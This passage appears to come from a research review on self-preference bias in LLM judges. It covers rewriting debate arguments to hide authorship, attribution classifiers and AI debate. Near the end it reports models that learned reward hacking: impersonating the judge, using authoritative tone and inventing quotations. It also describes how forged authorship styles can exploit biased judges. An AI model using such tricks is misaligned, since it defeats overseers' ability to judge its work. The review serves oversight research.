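Removing DeepSeek-V3 from the panel changed the two Llama judges' scores from 0.4 and 21.6 to 3.3 and 18.7 before any rewriting. Each score moved by 2.9 points, more than the 1.9 points by which rewriting lowered the 70-billion-parameter judge's score.

Adding the two scores in a pair gets around the problem. Let $w_A$ be the win rate that judge A gives its own answers, $w_B$ the win rate that judge B gives its own, and $g$ the panel's win rate for A's answers. Then

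$$(w_A - g) + \bigl(w_B - (1-g)\bigr) = w_A + w_B - 1$$

and the panel drops out. For the Llama pair the sum is 22.0 with either panel. Both judges must therefore have picked their own answer in at least 22% of the pairs, where they can't both have been right. After rewriting, the sum was 8.6, a reduction of 61%. For the Qwen pair it fell from 10.4 to 7.1, or 32%. The choice of panel can't explain these reductions.

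The sum still doesn't separate favouritism from guessing. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B judged every pair by coin toss, both before and after rewriting. That would produce all four Llama scores if the panel's win rate for the small model's answers rose from 31.3% to 42.8% and the large judge's win rate for its own answers fell from 72.0% to 58.6%. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger writer, could have caused both changes by tidying up the small model's clumsier answers, which would lower the scores without making either judge fairer.

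Another comparison by Chen and colleagues gives some reason to suspect this. The same 8-billion-parameter base model judged its answers against those of its chat-trained version. Their figures imply that the panel preferred the chat version in about 82% of pairs, while the base model picked its own answers about 44% of the time, not far from the 50% expected by chance.

The Qwen pair is better evidence because both judges had chat training. Even there, part of the bias is probably poor judging. In data from the same project, Roytburg and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 37.6% and other models' inferior answers 32.7%, so only 4.9 points were specific to its own answers. A reduction of about a third is a more cautious estimate than 60%, but it comes from one pair of models and one style.

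### Did the rewrites keep the meaning?

If DeepSeek-V3 changed what the answers said, a change in the verdicts would be weak evidence about the effect of style. To check for this, Chen and colleagues used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then used t-SNE, which places similar lists close together on a flat map. The original answers and the rewrites largely overlapped, and the researchers concluded that rewriting had little effect on meaning.

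This check is weak, partly because it covered only answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which isn't one of the four judges in the table. The overlapping clouds of points also show only that the rewrites as a group have roughly the same range of content as the originals. A rewrite that dropped a caveat or reversed a recommendation could still appear close to its original. For a debate, someone would have to compare the two versions claim by claim.

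The styles make changes of this kind more likely. In the invented dispute about the salty wells, the point that the wells changed in March and the depot opened in May might become a joke about time-travelling salt in a humorous rewrite. The joke adds no evidence, but a judge may well find the point more memorable and convincing. An "attractive" style could make a tentative claim sound confident. A plain style carries less of this risk, but it might leave more of each model's habits in place and so reduce the bias less.

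The appendix includes the prompts for answering and judging but not the one for rewriting, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek-V3 had instructions about length, layout or expressions of doubt.

### What explains the bias that remained?

Some bias remained after the change of style, so Chen and colleagues suggest that the content of the answers may also contribute to it. That is plausible, but the remaining bias could also come from a judge's guessing, which rewriting would not remove, or from original wording that DeepSeek-V3 kept.

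The researchers neither asked the judges to identify their own answers nor measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. The experiment can't show whether rewriting worked by preventing recognition, by reducing familiarity or by removing a style that the judge preferred. Recognition is an unlikely explanation for the small Llama judge, because Ackerman and Panickssery found that a closely related model, the base version of Llama 3 8B, couldn't distinguish its own text even from human text.

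Chen and colleagues separately analyzed attention, the weights that determine how much each word of the input affects a model's processing. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with its chat-trained version, and each model gave its own answers more attention than the other model gave them. Chen and colleagues suggest that this contributes to self-preference. Repeating the analysis on rewritten answers would show whether the extra attention depends on the wording or the content.

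The story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues comes close to perfectly uniform rewriting, since every selection drew on the same ready-made sentences. A simple classifier still identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by guessing, so the content was distinctive. If distinctive content were enough to produce self-preference, the judges should have favored their own selections. They did so only when the analysis included the two judges that barely distinguished good selections from bad, and the preference was then 0.18 points on the seven-point scale. On originality, the other eight judges rated their own selections 0.13 points lower than others'.

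Żatuchin, whose October 2026 review describes self-preference as "largely style-carried", cites no rewriting experiment other than the one by Chen and colleagues.

All four judges in the table date from 2024, so the results for current judges are uncertain. Newer judges still show considerable bias. Ansari and colleagues had eight 2026 models rank medical answers and told them not to guess which model wrote each one, but all eight still favoured their own. Rewriting those answers and having the models rank them again would be a much better test than the existing one, because all eight judges would see the same rewritten texts.

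### Is it only the layout?

Rewriting may have reduced the scores by removing something that judges reward regardless of who wrote the text. Layout is the obvious candidate. Many chat models format their answers in markdown, which uses symbols for headings, bold type and lists, and judges give higher scores to text formatted this way.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested this with 50 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced two versions of each answer with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Five judges compared the versions in both orders and could declare a tie. The preference score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. With no ties, a score of +0.76 would mean the judge chose markdown 88% of the time.

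| Judge | All questions | Factual questions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.90 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.80 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.40 | −0.45 |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown overall. The preference was strongest for factual and technical questions, which are the most likely subjects for a debate. By comparison, no judge's preference for the first or second position exceeded 0.04.

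Markdown might be easier to read, which would make preferring it reasonable. To find out, Soumik and a volunteer each compared 30 of the pairs without knowing which version would come first. They chose markdown in 57% of their verdicts. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. Two people are too few to settle the question, especially as they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Their 60 verdicts are enough to show that a judge at 97% differs from these two readers, but the difference between them and a judge at 73% could be partly chance.

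Length can have a similar effect. When Soumik padded answers to nearly three times their length without adding facts, Llama 3.3-70B and both Gemini judges preferred the padded versions, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones. A rewriter that evens out length would also remove this advantage.

#### Could layout explain the lower bias scores?

A preference that both judges share can't easily explain the results of Chen and colleagues. Suppose that model A uses more lists than model B and both judges favor lists equally. Judge A then picks A's answers more often, which raises $w_A$, but judge B does too, which lowers $w_B$. The two changes roughly cancel in the sum $w_A + w_B - 1$. Since rewriting reduced that sum in both pairs, it must have done more than remove a layout that both judges favored.

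Layout could still be the cause if the judges' preferences differ, and the scores from +0.10 to +0.76 show that they can. If model A writes more lists and judge A also favours lists more than judge B does, the sum will be positive even if neither judge recognises its own text. Judge A would favour lists by any other writer just as much. The same doubt applies to the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured, because they controlled for broad similarity in style but not for features such as markdown or lists.

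Having judges compare a third version of each answer, the original without its formatting, alongside the originals and the full rewrites would help to separate these effects. If removing the formatting were enough to eliminate the bias, a short script could replace the full rewrite, which might change the arguments. Soumik recommends evening out the formatting before a judge compares any models. In a debate, this would be worth doing even without self-preference, because bullet points shouldn't help a debater win.

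### Rewriting one text or both

Chen and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Mahbub and Feng, whose judges became more biased after paraphrasing the competitor's answer.

| Who changes the text | Which text | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside model replaces two words (Mahbub and Feng) | The judge's own answer | Accuracy when the judge's answer is wrong; recognition | Accuracy rises, recognition falls |
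| The judge paraphrases (Mahbub and Feng) | The competitor's answer | The same | Accuracy falls, recognition rises |
| An outside model rewrites in one style (Chen and colleagues) | Both answers | Win rate for the judge's own answers compared with a panel's | Bias falls by 30% to 61% |

Both results can hold because the two tasks give the judge different grounds for choosing between answers. In the reading test, the answers contradicted each other, and the reasons were too short to have much style to remove. Two answers to an everyday request can both be good, and at up to 200 words they have much more room to differ in style.

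The bias $b$ in Chen and colleagues' model can be split into a part from style and a part from agreement. Take two answers of equal quality, with invented values for each part. If style contributes 0.6 and agreement 0.2 on an everyday request, the judge picks its own answer 69% of the time, and removing the style part lowers this to 55%. If style contributes 0.2 and agreement 1.5 on a reading test, removing the style part only lowers the rate from 85% to 82%. The same rewriting could therefore work well on one task and hardly at all on another.

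This explains why paraphrasing might not help in the reading test, but not why it made the bias worse. The judge paraphrased only its competitor's answer and may have weakened it, which could account for the increase. DeepSeek-V3 had no answer of its own in the comparison and rewrote both texts, so any damage was more likely to affect both sides. The measures also differ, because Mahbub and Feng looked only at cases where the judge's answer was wrong and agreement always favours the wrong side, while the DBG score also covers cases where the judge's answer was better.

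In a debate, as in the reading test, the two sides contradict each other, so the judge's opinion will probably have a strong influence on the verdict. If the experimenter assigns the sides at random, that opinion favours neither model in the long run, but a preference for one model's style would help that model in every debate. Rewriting both texts can reduce this stylistic bias.

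## How much of a model's identity survives rewriting?

Chen and colleagues reduced self-preference by rewriting both answers, but they didn't check whether the new wording still revealed which model wrote each one. Attribution classifiers can test this. A classifier trained on rewritten text usually identifies the author far more often than chance, even after a thorough paraphrase. A judge has had no such training, so it may miss most of the cues the classifier uses.

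### What a classifier's accuracy measures

To build an attribution classifier, researchers give several models the same prompts, label each answer with the model that wrote it, train a program to predict the label, and test it on answers it hasn't seen. Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models, including ChatGPT and Claude, and used 10,000 from each for training. On the rest, their classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

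A classifier can beat chance only if the models' texts differ systematically, so accuracy above chance shows that the texts still contain information about which model wrote them. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that this information is gone, because a better classifier or more training examples might have found it.

Accuracy also limits how far any judge can favour one model's texts. Suppose a judge scores texts by models A and B from 0 to 1, with averages $s_A$ and $s_B$. We could turn this judge into a crude classifier by guessing "A" with a probability equal to the score. Given equal numbers of texts by each model, the guesses would be right with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(s_A - s_B)$. This can't exceed $a^*$, the accuracy of the best possible classifier, so

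$$s_A - s_B \le 2a^* - 1$$

If the best possible classifier accuracy is 55%, the average scores can differ by at most 10 percentage points, whether or not the difference is deserved. At 97%, they can differ by up to 94 points, which is almost no limit. A judge that compares two texts side by side has more information, so the classifier would have to see both too.

A classifier can use information other than style. The survey *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2023; current version September 2026) describes a test on news articles in which heavy rewriting barely changed the classifier's accuracy. This is probably because each journalist covered a fixed subject. A debate experiment that always gave one model the same side would have the same flaw, because a classifier could identify the model from its conclusion.

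### Paraphrasing the answers of eight models

Modarres and colleagues took one model from each of eight families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had them answer 799 prompts. Random guesses about which model wrote an answer would be right 12.5% of the time. GPT-4o mini then paraphrased every answer, with instructions to reword the whole text but keep every claim, number and qualification, as well as the tone, broad organisation and approximate length.

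In another version, a script removed formatting, capitals, punctuation and symbols from the paraphrases. It also cut up to 15 words from each end, where models tend to put stock phrases.

The researchers compared four groups of features. The behavioural group covers length, headings, lists, punctuation and repetition. The stylometric group covers vocabulary variety and the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The lexical group covers which words, word pairs and short strings of letters occur. The semantic group is an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent the text's meaning.

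| Features | Original | Paraphrased | Paraphrased and stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 52.4% | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Stylometric | 60.7% | 53.3% | 41.8% |
| Lexical | 80.1% | 68.2% | 53.9% |
| Semantic | 66.0% | 57.8% | 41.9% |
| All four combined | 81.4% | 71.9% | 55.9% |

Classification with all four feature groups keeps 86% of its original margin over chance on the paraphrases and 63% on the stripped paraphrases. The lexical features hold up best, and alone they do nearly as well as all four groups combined. The behavioural features lose little value under paraphrasing, since GPT-4o mini was instructed to keep the organisation, but they lose most of it once the script removes the layout.

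Using a script to trim the ends of the original answers and remove their formatting lowered accuracy to 71.9%, as much as the paraphrase did. Removing capitals and punctuation as well lowered it to 67.0%. A debate judge needs punctuation, and a debater needs its last 15 words, but a rewriter can drop stock openings and formatting with little loss.

Word choice probably survives a rewrite so well partly because words also carry content, which a faithful paraphrase has to keep. Modarres and colleagues point out that the embedding also picks up wording. The four groups therefore don't show how much of the remaining signal is style and how much is substance.

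Modarres and colleagues recomputed the features for every version of the text and used the same split between training and test prompts. This implies that they trained a separate classifier on each version, though they don't say so outright. Each classifier was trained on only about 640 answers per model, so one with more examples would probably score well above 55.9%.

Sun and colleagues, who had far more examples, found that much more survived. They also used GPT-4o mini as the rewriter, and they trained each classifier on text that had gone through the same change as the test text. With five chat models and chance at 20%, the results were:

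| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 91.4% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| Original words in random order | 88.9% |
| Layout alone, with a placeholder for the text | 73.1% |

Translation replaces every English word, so the classifier must have used features other than a model's favourite phrases, such as the points it makes or how much detail it gives. Of the three kinds of rewriting, only summarising made the model much harder to identify, and it did so by discarding content. A debate rewriter can't discard content without weakening the arguments.

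Neither paraphrasing prompt asked for a common style, so more targeted instructions might remove more of a model's identity. Wang describes an experiment in which a small model first noted a blogger's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation, then rewrote the text to suppress those traits. This lowered the score of a classifier choosing between ten bloggers from 66 to 26 out of 100, while an ordinary paraphrase lowered it to 37. However, the bloggers were people, and a model's habits may respond differently.

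### Which debates would give most away?

How accurately a classifier can identify the model that wrote an answer depends heavily on the task. Modarres and colleagues wrote 40 prompts for each of five tasks and classified the original answers by model, after training on answers to other prompts. Accuracy was 95.3% for arguments and advice, 84.7% for explanations and 87.8% for stories, but only 39.4% when the models had to combine four supplied notes and 35.9% when they had to rewrite a supplied passage.

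An open debate about policy resembles the argument prompts, which revealed the author most often. A debate about a story, like those run by Khan and colleagues, is closer to combining notes, because both sides draw on the same text. It may be fairly hard to tell which model wrote each side of such a debate even before any rewriting.

Individual models varied widely around the average for combining notes, though. The classifier recognised all of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers and 90% of Llama 4 Maverick's, but no more than 40% of any other model's. It may have labelled too many answers "Claude" or "Llama", which would raise those two figures even if the two models were no easier to recognise.

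Longer texts reveal more about which model wrote them. Modarres and colleagues paraphrased and stripped answers of at least 400 words, then tested the classifier on all or part of each one. Its accuracy was about 22% with 50 words from the beginning or the middle, about 27% with the last 50, and about 50% with the whole text.

A limit of 150 words per speech therefore hides the author less than it seems to, because after three rounds the judge has read up to 450 words from each side, about as much as the shortest answers in this test. Asking for short answers doesn't hide the author either. When Sun and colleagues told four open models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy in identifying the model fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%.

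#### Models from the same family

Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. For pairs of Llama models, the classifier of Modarres and colleagues was right 61% to 72% of the time on the original answers, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell to about 55% to 60% after paraphrasing and stripping. If no classifier could do better, the formula above would cap the difference in a judge's average scores at 10 to 20 points.

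Other related models differ much more. On original answers, accuracy was 83% in telling Claude Haiku 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4, and 94% in telling apart two releases of Mistral Small.

If a Llama judge favours all Llama models, it doesn't need to know which one wrote a text. Rewriting then has to hide the model family, and the results for eight families suggest that this is harder than hiding the specific model.

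### A classifier that has never seen a rewrite

Paraphrasing looks far more effective if the classifier has learned only from original texts. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, had seven models write about financial risks and trained a word-based classifier on the results. The classifier identified which model wrote an original passage 98.7% of the time. Accuracy was still 96.7% after translation into another language and back, but fell to 53.1% after paraphrasing and to 29.0% when the rewriter imitated the style of risk statements in company reports. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

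This last condition is the closest to uniform rewriting, since every passage was meant to end up in one register. But the rewriting had moved the authors' marks into features that the first classifier didn't use. When Armstrong added examples of the rewrites to the training data, a classifier based on short strings of letters reached 99.3% to 99.8% accuracy on the same kinds of rewriting. Accuracy on the imitations of company reports was still 83.4% when the training data included the other kinds of rewriting but not those imitations.

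Some of the improvement may come from the second classifier's different features, and financial summaries are a narrow kind of text. Still, *When New Generators Arrive* (2026) reports a result in the same direction. Paraphrasing cut a classifier's accuracy from 89.6% to 26.4%, and training the underlying text model to withstand such rewriting raised accuracy to 60.4%.

Someone who tests a debate rewriter with a ready-made classifier could therefore wrongly conclude that it hides which model wrote each argument. To find out what identifying information remains, they would have to train the classifier on the rewriter's output.

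### Removing one model's marks or imposing another's

A rewriter can also try to make a text look like a particular model wrote it. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, using summaries of the same documents by small versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Separate classifiers had been trained to tell the original summaries apart.

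For each pair of models, the researchers compiled instructions for turning one style into the other. To make a GPT summary look like Gemini's, for example, the rewriter should split long sentences and add words such as "this" and "also". A larger model followed the instructions to produce several versions, and a classifier picked the one that looked most like the target. A model with four billion parameters then learned to produce such rewrites in one step. The last stage of training rewarded faithfulness to the facts ahead of resemblance to the target.

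On news summaries, the classifiers assigned 70.2% of the small model's rewrites to the chosen target, compared with 39.3% for the best earlier rewriting method. Averaged over news, scientific papers, chat conversations and how-to articles, the rates were 60.8% and 33.1%. These classifiers were not used to train the rewriter.

Hiding a text's true author from classifiers is much easier than making the text pass as a chosen model's. In one example, a GPT summary rewritten to look like Gemini's was labeled "Grok". DIPPER, an ordinary paraphrasing program, caused the classifiers to misidentify the author 61.3% of the time across the four kinds of text. Because DIPPER doesn't imitate any particular model, the classifiers attributed its rewrites to a given target model only 20.4% of the time.

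The classifiers still named the true author of a paraphrase in 38.7% of cases, compared with 85.9% before rewriting and 25% by chance. By this measure, ordinary paraphrasing hides the author fairly well, but these classifiers were trained only on originals, and Armstrong's results suggest that retraining them on paraphrases would recover much of the lost accuracy.

For uniform rewriting, even a perfect escape rate would not be enough to hide which model wrote which text. If a rewriter made every GPT text look like Grok's and every Claude text look like Gemini's, the classifiers would never name the true author, but anyone who had seen a few labelled examples could still tell the two debaters apart. The rewriter has to give both texts the same identifying features.

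The forging results are somewhat encouraging, because the target model explained 82.6% of the variation in success across model pairs and the original author only 17.4%. Claude's style was the hardest to imitate, with a success rate of 39.7%, compared with 64% to 70% for the other three targets. If the target also matters more than the author for other styles, a rewriter should be able to convert most models' writing into a well-chosen target style. Success would not prove that all traces of the original author were gone.

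Forging also made the summaries less faithful. On a sample of 60 news articles, another model rated only 37% of the small model's rewrites as faithful or nearly so, compared with 75% of those by its larger teacher model. The rewrites that passed fooled the classifiers just as often as the rest, so the disguise didn't depend on the errors. But rewarding disguise in training can evidently produce a model that introduces errors, even when the reward prioritizes factual accuracy.

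A debater could use the same technique to exploit a biased judge by rewriting its own arguments in the style of the judge's model. Yuan and colleagues estimate that their small model can rewrite a thousand summaries for about one cent on a cheap rented processor. Uniform rewriting would counter this tactic, because the rewriter would replace the borrowed style along with the debater's own.

### The rewriter leaves marks of its own

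*A Ship of Theseus* (2023) argues that the original author of a paraphrased text should keep the credit where ideas matter, but that a program that looks for a model's style can't be expected to trace a heavily paraphrased text to its source. A debate judge can find evidence of the original model in the arguments and of the rewriter in the prose.

Yuan and colleagues detected traces of the rewriting model when they gave the classifiers a fifth label. When that label was "human", the classifiers assigned the target label to 70.4% of the rewrites by the team's small model, a version of Google's open Gemma. When it was a larger Gemma model, they assigned the target label to only 41.4% of the same rewrites, because they now labeled many of them "Gemma". The traces weren't specific to Gemma, though. The classifiers also chose "Gemma" for 72% of the rewrites by a second small model, built on Alibaba's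 Qwen.

*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) likewise found that rewrites by different models share a signature, mostly in how they phrase and frame a problem. A search model ranked documents with this signature slightly lower before it was trained on one kind of rewrite, and slightly higher afterward. A judge could be similarly biased for or against rewritten text.

The rewriter's marks fall equally on both sides if one rewriter, with the same instructions, changes both texts to about the same extent. Even a judge that likes the rewriter's prose would then have no stylistic reason to prefer either debater. This can fail in several ways:

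- One debater comes from the rewriter's family, so its text already sounds right and the rewriter changes it less.
- One side relies more on verified quotations, which the rewriter must leave alone.
- Different rewriters handle the two sides, so their marks reveal which side is which.

The last problem may affect Armstrong's paraphrases, since the paraphraser always came from a different model family than the author. If different authors therefore had different paraphrasers, the retrained classifier could have learned to recognise the paraphraser. In a debate, using one rewriter for both sides avoids this. Comparing how much of each text the rewriter changed would reveal the other two problems.

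### What a judge could do with the traces

A classifier trained to identify authors is much better at it than a model without that training. The models tested by Bai and colleagues did no better than chance at picking a text's author from a list of ten. A debate judge also has no labelled examples of the rewriter's output. Any ability it has to recognise its own style comes from training on ordinary text, so it is more like Armstrong's first classifier than the retrained one. For deliberate recognition, the 29% after the change of style is therefore probably a better guide than the 99% after retraining, though neither figure comes from a judge.

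Zhou and colleagues found traces of authorship in models' internal states that didn't show up in their answers. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, used Llama-3.1-8B's internal states to separate its own short news summaries from human ones almost perfectly, with or without the news article. The model's perplexity separated them nearly as well with the article, but no better than chance without it.

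This suggests that familiarity depends on what the judge has read. In debates where only the debaters see the story, the judge's own model's arguments may be less predictable to it than if it had read the story too. However, the comparison was between a model and people, and two models' arguments may differ in other ways.

A judge can also respond to a trace without being able to identify the author. For example, it might score arguments higher when they begin with a timeline. A faithful rewriter would often keep the timeline, and the classifier would count it as a trace of the author.

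Researchers would need to run a classifier and the judge on the same rewritten debates to find out how much of the remaining information the judge uses. If the classifier stayed accurate while the judge's bias disappeared, the surviving traces would not be biasing that judge, and researchers would not need a more aggressive rewrite, which might damage the arguments.

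## When would hiding authorship change the outcome of a debate?

Traces of authorship can change a verdict only if they help one side more than the other. Whether they change it depends on which models are debating, how they are related to the judge, and how close the debate is. If the debaters are two copies of the same model, there may be nothing to correct, but if only one debater comes from the judge's family, hiding authorship can change the outcome of a close debate.

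### Which debates can the bias tilt?

When two copies of one model debate, the judge's bias helps both sides and cancels out. The cancellation is exact only if both copies' writing is equally typical of the model. Khan and colleagues found that debaters often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer, so a model's writing may be less typical on one side than on the other.

The bias favors one debater if only that debater comes from the judge's model family. If the debaters are two different models from the judge's family, the bias partly cancels out. If neither is related to the judge, there is no self-preference or family preference to remove, although the judge may still prefer one debater's style.

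A judge may also hear from a single adviser with no opponent, a set-up that researchers call consultancy. The adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. A judge that favours the adviser's writing will trust the adviser more, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Judges do trust single advisers too much, but self-preference may not be the reason. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was a different model, a version of Llama 3. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that a single adviser also tended to raise human judges' confidence, whether or not the judges were correct.

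Carro and colleagues tested an adviser from the judge's own model family. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, answered questions about little-known technologies, heard advice from Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. Accuracy fell nearly as much, from 85.3% to 78.9%, when two copies of Opus debated the questions, even though any family preference should have cancelled out because both debaters were the same model. No other model judged the single adviser, so we can't tell how much of the first drop came from family preference.

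### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the debater defending the false answer has a slightly weaker argument, so that the quality gap is $\delta = -0.5$ from its point of view, and comes from the judge's family, which gives it a bias of $b = 0.6$. The probability that the false side wins is

$$P = \sigma(\delta + b)$$

Without bias, the false side wins 38% of the time. With bias it wins 52%, so the judge picks the weaker argument more often than not. If rewriting removes 60% of the bias, close to the largest reduction Chen and colleagues measured, $b$ falls to 0.24 and the false side wins 44% of the time. With their smallest reduction, 30%, it would still win 48%.

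The related debater will sometimes defend the true answer instead, and then the same bias helps the truth:

| Debater from the judge's family | False side wins without bias | With bias | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defends the false answer | 38% | 52% | 44% |
| Defends the true answer | 38% | 25% | 32% |
| Each half the time | 38% | 39% | 38% |

If the experimenter assigns the sides at random, the judge's overall accuracy barely changes. A researcher who measured only accuracy could therefore conclude that the judge was fair, or that rewriting had done nothing. But the bias does change who wins. Against an equally good opponent, the related debater wins 64% of its debates before rewriting and 56% after.

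Hiding authorship therefore matters most when people use debates to rank models, to reward them in training, or to settle a particular question. It would also affect overall accuracy if the debater related to the judge defended false answers more often than its opponent. As with single answers, it matters little when one argument is clearly better.

### What happened when different models debated?

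Khan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, although the models they used are now old. Their tournament had 20 debaters, which were versions of four models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Some debaters wrote several arguments and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive, and some revised their arguments after criticism.

The tournament had 40 matches, and each covered 291 questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The debaters argued both sides of every question, and the judge read each debate in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo judged the matches first, and then Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts. Changing the judge altered the rankings somewhat, but Khan and colleagues saw "no clear sign" that judges gave higher rankings to debaters built on their own model.

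The six matches between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 are a closer test, because both models also served as judges. The GPT-4-Turbo judge gave the GPT-4-Turbo debaters an average win rate of 52.7%, and the Claude judge gave them 55.2%. Self-preference would have produced the opposite order. The Claude judge was also more favourable to GPT-4-Turbo in five of the six matches.

For some debaters, GPT-4-Turbo picked the most persuasive candidate arguments, which complicates this comparison because the chosen arguments suited the GPT-4-Turbo judge, whichever model had written them. Khan and colleagues think this is why the Claude judge ranked such Claude debaters lower than the GPT-4-Turbo judge did. The strongest of them came fourth in the GPT-4-Turbo judge's ranking but seventh in the Claude judge's.

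In one match where neither side had help choosing or revising arguments, the GPT-4-Turbo debater won 58.2% of debates judged by its own model and 60.7% of those judged by Claude. If the debates are independent, chance could move this difference by almost six percentage points, so the match could have missed self-preference that made the debater's win rate about three points higher under its own model than under Claude.

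It would almost certainly have detected a bias as large as the one in the worked example. If both judges had a bias of 0.6 towards their own model, the two win rates would differ by nearly 30 points. Even the bias of 0.24 left after rewriting would produce a gap of about 12 points.

GPT-3.5-Turbo shows stronger signs of self-preference, but poor judging could also explain them. Its debaters played eight matches against other models, and in all eight the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge gave them a higher win rate than either of the other judges did. The average was 41%, compared with 29% from the GPT-4-Turbo judge. Most of these debaters were losing, and a judge that can't tell good arguments from bad ones will push any win rate towards 50%.

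Matches between two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo suggest that this happened. In one match, the GPT-4-Turbo judge gave the stronger version 77% and the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge gave it 64%. Both debaters were the same model, so self-preference can't explain the difference.

These results are reassuring about the judges of 2023 but are weaker evidence about current ones. Ansari and colleagues found clear self-preference in all eight 2026 models that ranked medical answers. The debate format, with its word limits and checked quotations, may also have reduced self-preference in these results.

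#### Newer evidence

More recent experiments have used different models as debaters, but their designs don't isolate the effect of authorship. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated one another on 145 questions without a right answer, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged all the debates. A high win rate for Claude Sonnet 4 could therefore mean that it argued well or that the judge favoured its own family. Having a second judge from another family read the same transcripts would help to separate these explanations.

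*Re-Search* (2026) compared judges from several model families in a two-player questioning game about research ideas, not a debate. Each judge rated the questioner from its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other two judges did. GPT-5.4 still came first under every judge, and the Qwen judge ranked its own family's model last. The differences between the models were large enough to outweigh the preference at those places in the ranking. If the models had been more closely matched, the preference might have changed the result.

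*When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) studied discussions in which models read one another's answers and can change their own. When labels showed which model wrote each answer, models deferred to others or trusted themselves too much, and removing the labels reduced both problems. The effects were similar in groups of different models and grew over more rounds. A debate transcript should therefore use neutral names from the first round. The experiment removed only labels, so it doesn't show whether rewriting the arguments as well would help further.

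### Could training bring the problem back?

When the two debaters are identical, the judge's self-preference favors neither side, but it could still affect how the debaters learn. No experiment has shown this directly, so the following argument is an inference.

Suppose developers train a debater by having it write two speeches for the same side and rewarding the one the judge finds more convincing. Arnesen and colleagues used a method of this kind, with the judge's confidence in the speaker's answer as the reward. If two speeches are equally sound but the judge finds the wording of one more familiar, that one may earn a slightly higher reward. An advantage of 0.2 on the scale of $b$ would make it win 55% of the time instead of 50%. Over thousands of comparisons, the debater would learn to write that way, even if it came from a different model family and had never seen the judge's prose.

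Both copies would learn the same habit, so its effect would still mostly cancel out in the final verdict. But the debater would have spent part of its training on wording instead of better arguments. Two speeches by the same model also vary by chance, so the one more familiar to the judge could win a close debate. If the trained debater later faced a debater that had not trained with this judge, it would have an advantage unrelated to the strength of its case.

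Uniform rewriting during training would remove most of this reward. The judge would see both speeches in the rewriter's words, so a debater could no longer gain by choosing wording that the judge prefers, though it could still gain by choosing points that the judge finds plausible. It might also learn to exploit the rewriter, for example by writing cautious sentences that the rewriter tends to make confident. Rewriting every training speech would also add computation and could introduce errors.

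Some evidence supports the first step of the argument. Khan and colleagues found that the judge became less accurate when a different model picked the most persuasive arguments. They attribute this to the two models' different preferences, which suggests that arguments optimised for one judge suit that judge in particular.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* gives a reason to doubt that familiarity is the main problem. In that 2026 experiment, Gemma-3-12B trained on maths problems with a copy of itself as the judge. In three of five runs, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, but the answers were correct no more often. When a Qwen judge read the same answers, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 35% to 62% and 64% in two of those three runs. Gemma had learned to write answers that persuaded judges from both families, so a preference specific to Gemma can't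 explain most of the gain.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as a fixed judge. Without an opponent, the solver learned tricks such as inserting remarks that impersonated the judge, which it did in about 90% of its answers less than a third of the way through training. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge got steadily worse at spotting wrong answers.

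Adding a critic, played by the same model, kept the judge's performance stable for much longer. The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. This worked only once the researchers limited the length of the critiques, because in early trials the critic had won almost every debate by writing long ones.

A rewriter could remove the impersonation, the emphatic tone and some of the padding, but it would leave false claims in place, such as the quotations that the critic, with a weakened judge, learned to invent from the solution it was attacking. Rewriting might even make these quotations more believable by removing the capitals and bold type that came with them. Kenton and colleagues didn't measure how familiar the text was to the judge. Tracking the text's perplexity during training, for both the judge and an unrelated model, would show whether debaters drift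 towards the judge's own wording.

### What stays after rewriting?

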